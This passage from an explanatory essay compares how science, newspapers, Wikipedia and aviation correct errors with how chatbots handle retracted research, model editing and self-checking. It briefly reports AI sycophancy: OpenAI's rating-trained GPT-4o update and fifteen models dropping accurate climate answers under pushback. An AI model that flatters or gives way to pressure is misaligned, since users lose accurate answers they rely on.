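Abstention made the self-rated experts more willing to accept advice. The researchers attribute this partly to abstention reducing the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgment. Other participants became less willing to accept advice, but this drop could be due to chance. If both changes are real, they roughly cancel out across the whole sample, so an average would hide the effect on the experts.

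The abstentions were random and all the advice was good, so accepting more of it was an improvement. In ordinary use, an AI that abstains may still give wrong advice, and experts who trust it more could accept more of the wrong advice too.

### Links and the habit of checking

Links to sources give readers evidence they can examine for themselves, which a confidence score can't. But a link can also make an answer seem more credible to people who never open it. Warren and colleagues summarize earlier research in which sources increased people's confidence in answers. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, but many didn't click the links. More people used the evidence when it was shown inside the answer, for example in a drop-down panel.

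Most chatbot users check answers at least occasionally. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 39 said they never checked answers and 14 said they always did. Searching the web and reading the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that some users always check and others never do. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate. A warm tone made users more likely to agree with wrong answers.

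## How human institutions find and correct errors

People who use other sources of information rarely check them either. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi et al., 2020) found that readers of the English Wikipedia click on a reference about once in 300 page views. Readers who don't check are protected from mistakes only to the extent that other people find them.

Social epistemology, a branch of philosophy, studies how people depend on one another for knowledge. An older tradition distrusted this dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, John Locke denied that other people's opinions could give anyone genuine knowledge, and the Royal Society's motto means roughly "take no one's word for it". Several philosophers have since argued that knowledge becomes reliable because people can criticize one another's claims, even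 though each person often errs.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that human judgment is valuable because people can correct it when it is wrong, so others should rely on it only while the means of correcting it are always at hand. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building a laboratory on his island and writing papers that agreed with everyone else's science. Popper thought this work would still lack something essential, because nobody else could check it. On this view, scientific objectivity comes from scientists criticizing one another's work and does not require any single scientist to be impartial.

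Criticism achieves little if nobody responds to it. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino therefore set four conditions for effective criticism. A community needs recognized places to publish criticism, and its members must sometimes change their minds because of it. Critics and authors must share standards they can appeal to, and qualified members must have equal intellectual authority.

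These arguments don't show that any particular institution works. Alvin Goldman proposed judging social practices by how reliably they lead people to true beliefs. Applying that standard to an institution means measuring how many errors it finds, how long it takes to find them, and who hears about them.

Philosophers have long disagreed about when to believe testimony. David Hume held that readers need independent evidence of a source's reliability before they believe it, while Thomas Reid held that they may believe it unless they have a reason for doubt. Error correction helps readers on either view. A public record of past mistakes is the kind of evidence Hume required, and a correction attached to a false claim gives readers who follow Reid a reason to doubt it.

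### Six functions

Error correction involves at least six functions, and an institution can perform one well while neglecting another:

1. A named author answers for the claim.
2. A fixed public text lets critics and authors refer to the same words.
3. Someone independent checks the claim and gains nothing if others accept it.
4. Outsiders have a right to challenge the claim and get a response.
5. A visible correction tells new readers what was wrong.
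6. Notice reaches the people who already relied on the error.

The table shows how four institutions handle them.

| Function | Science | Newspapers | Wikipedia | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | Every author of a paper | Usually the reporter | A username, often a pseudonym | Incident reporters stay confidential |
| Fixed public text | The published paper | The print edition, but web pages can change | Every past version of an article | The investigation report |
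| Independent check | Peer reviewers and replicators | Little, since editors work for the paper | Other volunteers, after publication | Investigators separate from the regulator |
| Right to challenge | Letters, comments and replications | Complaints to the paper or a press body | Anyone can edit or object | Staff can report hazards, and parties can contest findings |
| Visible correction | Erratum or retraction notice | Correction notice | A new version, with the old one on record | Changed procedures and equipment |
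| Notice to users | Rare | Rare | Rare | Alerts and binding directives |

### Science: peer review and replication

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editors usually ask a few researchers in the same field to review it. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) measured how many mistakes these reviewers catch. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

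Reviewers in the BMJ experiment who took a course or used a self-study package after the first paper improved only slightly. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may improve error detection slightly. Reviewers had similar trouble finding errors in a 1998 study described in *The Peer Review Process*. Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

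Using several reviewers helps, but they tend to miss the same errors because some are harder to see than others. Three reviewers who each had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error would together miss 34% of the errors, and overlap in what reviewers miss raises that figure. In a study by Schroter and colleagues, the error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. A favorable review may therefore mean only that the reviewer overlooked the problem.

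Replication is a stronger check, because other researchers repeat the study and collect new data. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect. If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should also have found a significant effect, but only 35 did. Camerer and colleagues (2018) similarly repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and confirmed 13.

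One failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong, since the participants may have differed or chance may have hidden a real effect. But chance alone cannot explain a drop from 89 to 35.

Replicators also need to know exactly what the original researchers did. Errington and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 cancer papers and found that no paper described its experiments fully enough to design a replication without asking its authors. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

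Even a clear failure to replicate may not change what other researchers write. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that after a finding had failed to replicate, only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure.

### Science: errata and retractions

Journals correct limited mistakes with a notice called an erratum. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found errata for 24 of 127 articles used in 40 systematic reviews of medical evidence, which combine the results of many studies. The errata listed 38 errors, six of them serious enough to affect a study's conclusions. One article, for example, had reported a drug dose as effective when the improvement was not significant. A reviewer who missed an article's erratum would have carried such a mistake into the review.

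Errata can appear fairly quickly. *Does haste make waste?* found a median delay of 76 days for 18 papers on COVID-19 treatments, although the longest was 511. Treatment advice was changing rapidly during the pandemic, so even 76 days could be too late for some patients.

Retraction, which withdraws a whole paper, takes much longer. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) studied 2,047 retracted papers and found an average delay of 33 months. The average was 50 months for papers published by 2002 and 24 months for later ones. This difference overstates the improvement, because journals had not yet made the slowest retractions of the newer papers.

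Many flawed papers are not retracted. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* reports mathematical or factual discrepancies in 42 of 50 retracted clinical trials and 24 of 50 unretracted ones. Not every discrepancy justifies a retraction, but the absence of a retraction notice is only weak evidence that a paper is correct.

Institutions are worst at notifying people who relied on an error. Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, describes an example in *When Errors Become Consensus*. In 2008, a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease because of falsified data. Over the next eleven years, more than 100 papers, reviews and textbooks cited it positively. Schneider and colleagues (2020) traced the trial's citations and found that 107 of the 112 later ones whose wording they could examine did not mention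 the retraction.

That trial was typical. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) analyzed about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited work after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing authors may have read the work before it was retracted, and others may have used a copy without the notice. Hu points out that a retraction changes the original document but not the work built on it or the AI models that learned from it. Publishers have tools for passing on news of retractions, such as a public database and a button that shows a paper's current status, but use them unevenly.

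### Newspapers: corrections and complaints

Newspapers work to shorter deadlines than journals and rarely have outsiders check a story before printing it. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, studied how often newspapers correct the resulting errors. His team collected 3,600 local stories from ten US newspapers and asked a main source in each to list any factual mistakes. Slate reported that about 69% of the sources replied and that they found 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those they assessed.

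The newspapers corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories, or just under 2%. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the mistake. Some of the others thought the error was too small to matter, some expected a correction to do little good, and some feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

Sources said they had reported errors in 130 of the stories, but the newspapers corrected only four of these, or 3%. Yet in surveys, most US newspaper editors and reporters believed that a correction always follows once they learn of an error.

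The method relies on sources to identify errors, and sources and reporters often disagree. Maier counted only factual errors to limit this problem, and Slate describes most of them as minor, such as a wrong age or job title. But *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports a closely related analysis of 14 US newspapers in which the two most common factual errors were misquotations and inaccurate headlines, which are easier to dispute. Even if half of the 1,220 complaints had been mistaken, the correction rate would have been below 4%.

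Porlezza and colleagues found factual errors in 48% of the US stories that sources assessed, 60% of the Swiss ones and 52% of the Italian ones. But only 15% of the Italian sources replied, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

Newspapers correct so few of their errors that the number of corrections they print is a poor measure of accuracy. A source that admits more errors may just be looking harder for them. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, according to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007). By 2004, the paper was publishing a telephone number and email address for reporting mistakes. When National Public Radio, a US broadcaster, adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

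Published corrections often leave out what readers need. The Wilson Quarterly's *forget the error* describes a study in which only 30% of newspaper corrections specified when the error had happened and very few explained how. Online, some news organizations have deleted a false story without explanation, so readers who believed it find no sign that it was wrong.

Readers can also complain to an outside body. Most large newspapers in Britain belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which says in its *IPSO Annual Report* that it investigated 555 complaints in 2025 and resolved more than two-thirds of them in favor of the public. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) instead bases its percentages on 6,284 complaints that IPSO rejected or assessed. IPSO upheld 53 of these at a hearing, which is less than 1%. Settlements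 and upheld complaints together came to less than 4%.

The panel oversees a competing system of press regulation, so it has an interest in the comparison. The two sets of figures can both be accurate, but neither shows what share of real errors IPSO corrected, because nobody knows how many of the rejected complaints were justified. The panel's point about powers is easier to assess. IPSO has never fined a newspaper and cannot require one to apologize.

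### Wikipedia: checking after publication

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit an article, and most checking happens afterward. The site saves every version with the time and the editor's username, so readers can compare any two versions and see who changed what. An editor who finds a false statement can restore (or "revert" to) the earlier text in seconds. Wikipedia's rules also require citations for claims that someone might dispute, so that editors can settle arguments by checking the source.

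Wikipedia's editors usually repair obvious damage quickly. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004) found that when somebody deleted most of an article, half of the deletions lasted less than three minutes, though a few lasted so long that the average was 7.7 days. Priedhorsky and colleagues (2007) estimated that editors repaired 42% of damage before more than about one reader had seen it, but that 11% stayed up for more than 100 views.

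Wikipedia editors take longer to remove plausible false claims than to restore pages that someone has blanked. The philosopher P. D. Magnus (2008) inserted 36 invented claims into Wikipedia articles about dead philosophers, and editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. Magnus then removed the rest, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would have stayed up.

In the best-known case, somebody edited the Wikipedia biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler in May 2005 to say that people had suspected him of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. Wikipedia removed the false claim about four months later, that autumn, but it remained for another three weeks on two websites that had copied the article. Editors could use Wikipedia's edit history to see what had changed and when, but not to remove the copies or alert anyone who had read them.

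Software now does much of the routine checking on Wikipedia. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied periods in 2011 when a program that automatically reverts vandalism stopped working. Damaging edits lasted nearly twice as long during those periods, although volunteers eventually removed most of them. The program recognized vandalism by patterns in the edits, which are little help in catching a false date in a well-written sentence.

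Despite these gaps, the process can produce articles about as accurate as those of a conventional encyclopedia. In 2005, the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*. That comparison and the survival times for false edits are more than 15 years old and date from a period when Wikipedia had fewer automatic checks.

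### Aviation: reporting without blame

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to describe mistakes and near misses, including their own. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish the people who report, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions before they remove all identifying details and add the report to a public database. When a report reveals an urgent hazard, the analysts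 alert the FAA, airlines or airports.

In return for a report, the FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation of the rules if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. This arrangement gives up the named authorship that science uses to hold people responsible, because the person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it.

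The system has collected more than two million reports. Like newspaper corrections, they can't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports about one runway may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that a local safety campaign has led more people to report.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and publishes the evidence, the probable cause and its recommendations. The board is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, whose own decisions may have contributed to the accident. It can't make rules, but the Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. No comparable law requires scientists to answer critics of their papers. Courts can't use the board's report in lawsuits over damages, which keeps the investigation of causes separate from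 the dispute over who should pay.

Flying has become much safer since these practices began. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate that passenger deaths worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation, training and warning systems also contributed, so reporting and investigation account for only part of this 39-fold improvement.

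A prompt warning can still fail to prevent further harm if the error is not fully fixed. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty sensor data led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, but the order did not name the software, and airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the model worldwide after the second.

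Aviation also has advantages that other institutions lack. A crash is hard to overlook, and the regulator knows who operates each aircraft and can order every operator to make a change. Journal editors don't know who has read a paper, and a false sentence in a newspaper seldom has such visible effects.

### When writing becomes cheaper than checking

All this checking takes people's time. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the expertise and months of work needed to write a plausible paper used to act as a hidden filter, limiting the number of unreliable papers. AI has made plausible papers easy to write, but a reviewer still has to work out what each one claims and whether the evidence supports it. A field can keep up only while the number of papers multiplied by the time needed to check each one stays within the time its members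 have.

Paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and sell authorship, were already straining that limit. Richardson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling about every 1.5 years, and retractions about every 3.3 years. If both trends continued for ten years, suspected paper-mill articles would multiply about a hundredfold and retractions about eightfold.

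The pressure is visible at arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Volunteer moderators screen submissions for basic standards but do not review the results. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the number of submissions arXiv receives each September.

| Year | Submissions in September |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 |
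| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions first doubled over eight years, then doubled again in two. Submissions in September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all of its authors, and the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large teams will take turns submitting to get around the limit.

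Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month of data can't show whether the cap slowed the growth, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has made the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time its volunteers have. A researcher whose AI tools produce a sound result every week now has to hold back most of those results or publish them elsewhere. The limit does treat careful and careless authors alike, but arXiv cannot tell them apart with little effort, which is the problem Ma describes, and many weak papers also delay the good ones.

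Penalties for bad papers would be better targeted, but someone has to identify the papers first. In May 2026, arXiv announced a ban on authors who submit AI-generated content without checking it. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reported doubts that arXiv's staff could enforce the policy at the scale required.

Ma proposes making papers easier to check by publishing each with a "blueprint", a diagram that links every claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. A reviewer could then examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument from prose. The idea comes from mathematics, where teams divide a long proof into small steps and a computer verifies each one. Outside mathematics, a person or an AI system would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and drawing the diagram would add to authors'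 work.

### Language models as checkers of papers

AI may also make checking easier. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second copy reviewed the reported mistakes and removed false alarms.

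The checker flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed that 263 of them (83%) were real mistakes. They made these judgments themselves, and outside experts might have been stricter.

Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics, at 67%, and worst on wrong cross-references, at 54%. The overall result is not comparable with the share of major errors that BMJ reviewers caught, which was about half as large. The BMJ errors concerned how researchers had designed and reported medical trials, while many of the planted errors in the five papers were slips that a patient reader could find by recalculating.

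Some of the errors the checker found could be detected only with information from outside the paper. For example, it flagged a paper that gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. The checker could not search the web, so the correct figure must have come from its training. It also proposed correct fixes for 76% of the mistakes it identified.

A flag alone does not show that a paper is unreliable, since the checker flagged 99% of the papers it checked. An editor would need to know which mistakes matter. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model rated 76 as ones that could affect a paper's results or their interpretation, and the human reviewers rated 86 that way. Both gave that rating to 62 of the mistakes. Editors who read only the flags the model rated as serious would have missed 24 of the 86 that the reviewers rated as serious.

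Other models have done much worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to an AI conference and asked two open-weight models to review them. The models found 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to check the numbers and figures against each other. They detected none of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the paper's tables show it rising.

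The models' overall judgments were not very useful either. When given only the text, the models gave clearly rejected papers about the same average score as clearly accepted ones, between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10. Human reviewers gave the rejected papers 3.4 and the accepted ones 6.8. Half of the models' text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received.

Alharbi's models were older and weaker than GPT-5 and were mainly asked to write a review, while Bianchi and colleagues built a system only to find errors. The gap between 12% and 60% probably reflects these two differences and the kinds of errors planted. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so current systems may find more errors.

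False alarms would add a lot of work at arXiv's scale. If Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged mistakes at the same rate in the 40,363 papers submitted in September 2026, it would produce about 188,000 flags, roughly 32,000 of them wrong. Moderators who spent ten minutes on each flag would need more than 31,000 hours. Sending the flags to authors before publication would spread out that work, and authors are well placed to recognize a false alarm in their own paper. But they also have a reason to dismiss real mistakes, so someone independent would still have to check the serious cases.

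A checker that reads only the paper can't tell whether the researchers collected the data they describe. A report of an invented trial may contain no contradictions, and finding the fraud then requires the original records or a new experiment.

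## What happens when a model's error is found

In 2012, a journal retracted a paper that had named *Acinonyx kurteni* as the earliest known species of cheetah. The species had been identified from a single fossil, which was a forgery. Twelve years later, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether *A. kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, and the model still confirmed the retracted claim (*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, 2025).

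The table shows how far each of the six functions of error correction would apply if a reader who knows about the forgery got the same answer from a chatbot today.

| Function | A chatbot's false answer |
|---|---|
| Named author | The developer answers for the model, but nobody there wrote or approved this answer |
| Fixed public text | None, since the answer appears in one private chat and the next one may differ |
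| Independent check | Outside testers, who cover a small sample of questions |
| Right to challenge | A feedback button, usually with no duty to reply |
| Visible correction | Later answers may be right, but nothing marks the earlier one as wrong |
| Notice to users | Rare |

Even confirming an error can be difficult, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. Thelwall and colleagues asked the model about 61 claims from retracted papers, ten times each. For 38 of the claims, at least one answer was that the claim was true, but for five of those, at least one other answer was that it was unproven or untrue.

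If a model gives a particular false answer 30% of the time, a developer who tries the question once after a complaint has a 70% chance of missing the error. Ten tries reduce that chance to about 3%. The developer also needs repeated tries to confirm a repair. If the false answer appeared 1% of the time before the repair, the developer would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% sure that the repair had made any difference.

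### What developers do with error reports

Chatbots usually let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings in training. A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy, but it doesn't show that the answer was false. Someone who believes in *A. kurteni* might give one to a correct answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an additional reward based on users' ratings. The model became too eager to please, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the new reward had probably weakened another that kept flattery in check. The public withdrawal corrected the model's general behavior but didn't show users which of the answers they had received were wrong.

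Developers publish test scores and release notes for whole models, but none of the largest developers appears to publish a list of false answers it has confirmed and fixed. When Thelwall and colleagues searched OpenAI's help pages in June 2025, they found nothing about retracted research. OpenAI's help chatbot told them that ChatGPT would not filter out such research or warn users about it unprompted.

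A developer that stores conversations could notify misled readers more easily than a newspaper can, because it could find the accounts that received a false answer. But it would have to search private chats, and it would miss deleted chats and people who got the answer from a user.

### Full Fact's tests

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested whether publishing a correction changes what chatbots tell people. It asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its fact checks, and counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used the fact checks to correct their answers about fake images of Earth, while two other Gemini models still gave wrong answers. Grok also fixed one error but introduced another.

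The same published correction therefore reached users of some models but not others, even among models from the same company. It also did not reach people who had asked earlier and not returned.

Full Fact has since started asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report on this project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks. Staff manually judged whether the repeated answers to 22 questions were accurate, current, consistent, transparent about sources and uncertainty, and responsible on civic topics such as voter ID.

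Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind some of the most sensitive questions. But models sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The models also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one stopped answering coherently.

The right correction depends on the error. An outdated figure needs a newer source, and a rule that holds in England but not in Scotland needs a caveat. If a user only clicks thumbs-down, the developer can't tell which kind of error the model made.

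Daily repetition also finds errors that a single test would probably miss. Over ten weeks, each model answers each question about 70 times. If a false answer has a 5% chance of appearing on any day, 70 tests have a 97% chance of catching it at least once.

Chatbots did better in a second test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news and helped write the questions, had already fact-checked the stories, so a chatbot that searched the web may have found a rebuttal. Full Fact, by contrast, asked its questions both before and after it had published a rebuttal.

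AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots in NPR's test. Google says its version, AI Overviews, has 2.5 billion users a month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

### How models treat retracted research

Retractions are a good test of whether corrections reach models, because a journal has already identified the error and published a notice. Thelwall and colleagues started with 217 papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that critics had questioned. They chose papers with heavy coverage in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, to maximize the chance that the model's training data included the problems.

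Researchers gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other known problems, and asked it to rate each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. On a four-point scale, 73% of the papers had an average score between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). Most of the problems were public before the model's training data ended, so the cut-off date explains little of its failure to mention them.

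Thelwall and colleagues asked directly about 61 claims from retracted papers and received 610 answers. Of these, 44% called the claim true or probably true, another 10% said that research supported it, and 13% called it partly true. Only seven answers (1%) called a claim false. Many of the positive answers may be correct, since a retraction removes the support for a claim without proving the opposite. The researchers identify only the cheetah claim as demonstrably false.

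The model expressed doubt every time about five claims, three of which concerned COVID-19. It may have seen many rebuttals of those claims in training, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful about the subject.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers, all retracted before October 2023, and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access. GPT-OSS recognized 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 25 (16%) and DeepSeek-R1 19 (12%).

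The models often explained a "no" by noting that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction. Thelwall suggests that they may have learned about some of the retractions in a form they could not connect to a title and abstract. When the models recognized a retraction, they often got the details wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the withdrawal of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility, but according to the journal's notice, the paper misreported its measurements, its data processing and the origin of its materials.

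The models rarely reported retractions that had not happened. When Thelwall gave them the full text of papers that had not been retracted, they made this error in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. Some of these answers included an invented retraction notice with a journal name and reasons.

Commercial chatbots have also done badly at identifying retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list had 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly labeled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers, which suggests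 they judged papers partly by the author's reputation.

Three months later, the researchers retested seven of the chatbots. The answers had changed, and some now described papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless. The hedging would be useful if the flagged papers were much more likely to be retracted than the rest, but only a test of discrimination could show that.

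Language models also use retracted work when answering ordinary questions. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes a test of GPT-4o with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. GPT-4o cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study by Yao and colleagues in which ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells.

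*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI systems that review scientific literature:

R = 1 − U / C

C is the number of works cited in support of a claim, or 1 if there are none, and U is the number of those works that are retracted and carry no warning. A report that cites 20 works, one of them retracted and unmarked, scores 0.95. Retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly might score about 0.998 without checking for them. The score is therefore more informative on subjects where fraud or dispute is common.

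Models miss retractions, and so do researchers, who rarely mention the retraction when they cite retracted work. A model trained on their papers is exposed to the false claim much more often than to the correction.

### Updating what a model can look up

The quickest way to correct an error is to update the documents a chatbot can search, without changing the model. Many chatbots can search an index of documents before they answer. The search system finds passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, so a newly indexed retraction notice can change the next answer.

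Two of the records that Thelwall and colleagues first submitted to a model accidentally contained a retraction notice instead of an abstract. The model gave these papers average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4, far below most of the others, which suggests that models can respond well to a notice in their input.

A correction in the search index doesn't help if the model doesn't search, if the search misses the correction, or if the model trusts another document more. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested the last problem by giving one plausible document with a false conclusion to research agents, which search and compare many documents. The agents often adopted that conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved and when the other documents were enough to work out the right answer.

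Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that evidence people had selected for quality helped models classify claims more than reasoning or web search did. Models relying on their own knowledge scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning added 0.06, and web search did not make them reliable. Someone has to maintain the selected evidence, though, and each service that uses its own index has to receive corrections separately.

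### Editing and retraining the model

Developers can also change what the model has stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that some middle layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. A grid of numbers, W, turns a pattern that represents a subject, k, into one that carries facts about it. To replace a fact, the method first finds a pattern v that leads to the desired answer. It then changes the grid to

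W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. C summarizes the patterns in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change from disturbing other subjects more than necessary.

Changing one fact usually changes others. A model that no longer calls *A. kurteni* the earliest cheetah should also change its answer to "Which is the oldest known cheetah species?" *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models also updated related facts after 5,000 edits. The editing methods often failed to update these facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

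Many edits in a row can also damage a model. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that models slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly. They tested older and smaller models than today's leading chatbots, and newer editing methods may do less damage. Editing also requires a replacement answer. For the forged fossil, the answer is that the species never existed, but many retractions cast doubt on a claim without establishing what is true.

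Retraining can deal with many errors at once. A developer can remove retracted papers from the training text, attach retraction notices to them, or add examples that teach the model to mention a retraction. But removing a paper, such as the retracted omega-3 trial, does not remove the claims that others copied from it. Users also have to wait for the next version, which may bring new errors. Retraining does not change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the developer has no list of the people using them.

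### Asking the model to check itself

A user who suspects an error can ask the model to look again. This helps only if the check repairs more answers than it spoils. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the check repairs and b the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a)f − ab

Checking a model's answers raises its accuracy only if the check corrects more wrong answers than it makes right answers wrong. For a model that is 80% accurate, the share of wrong answers corrected must be more than four times the share of right answers made wrong. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times as large, so a check that improves a weak model can make a strong one worse.

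In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without any outside information, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Developers have since trained models to check their work as they reason, so the drop may not be the same size in current models.

A model may also change its answer because the user pressed it to. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. A reader who disputes the cheetah answer therefore learns little from an apology, because the model might have apologized for a correct answer too. Asking for a source, or repeating the question in a new chat without mentioning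 the objection, avoids some of that pressure.

### Why a second model is not an independent check

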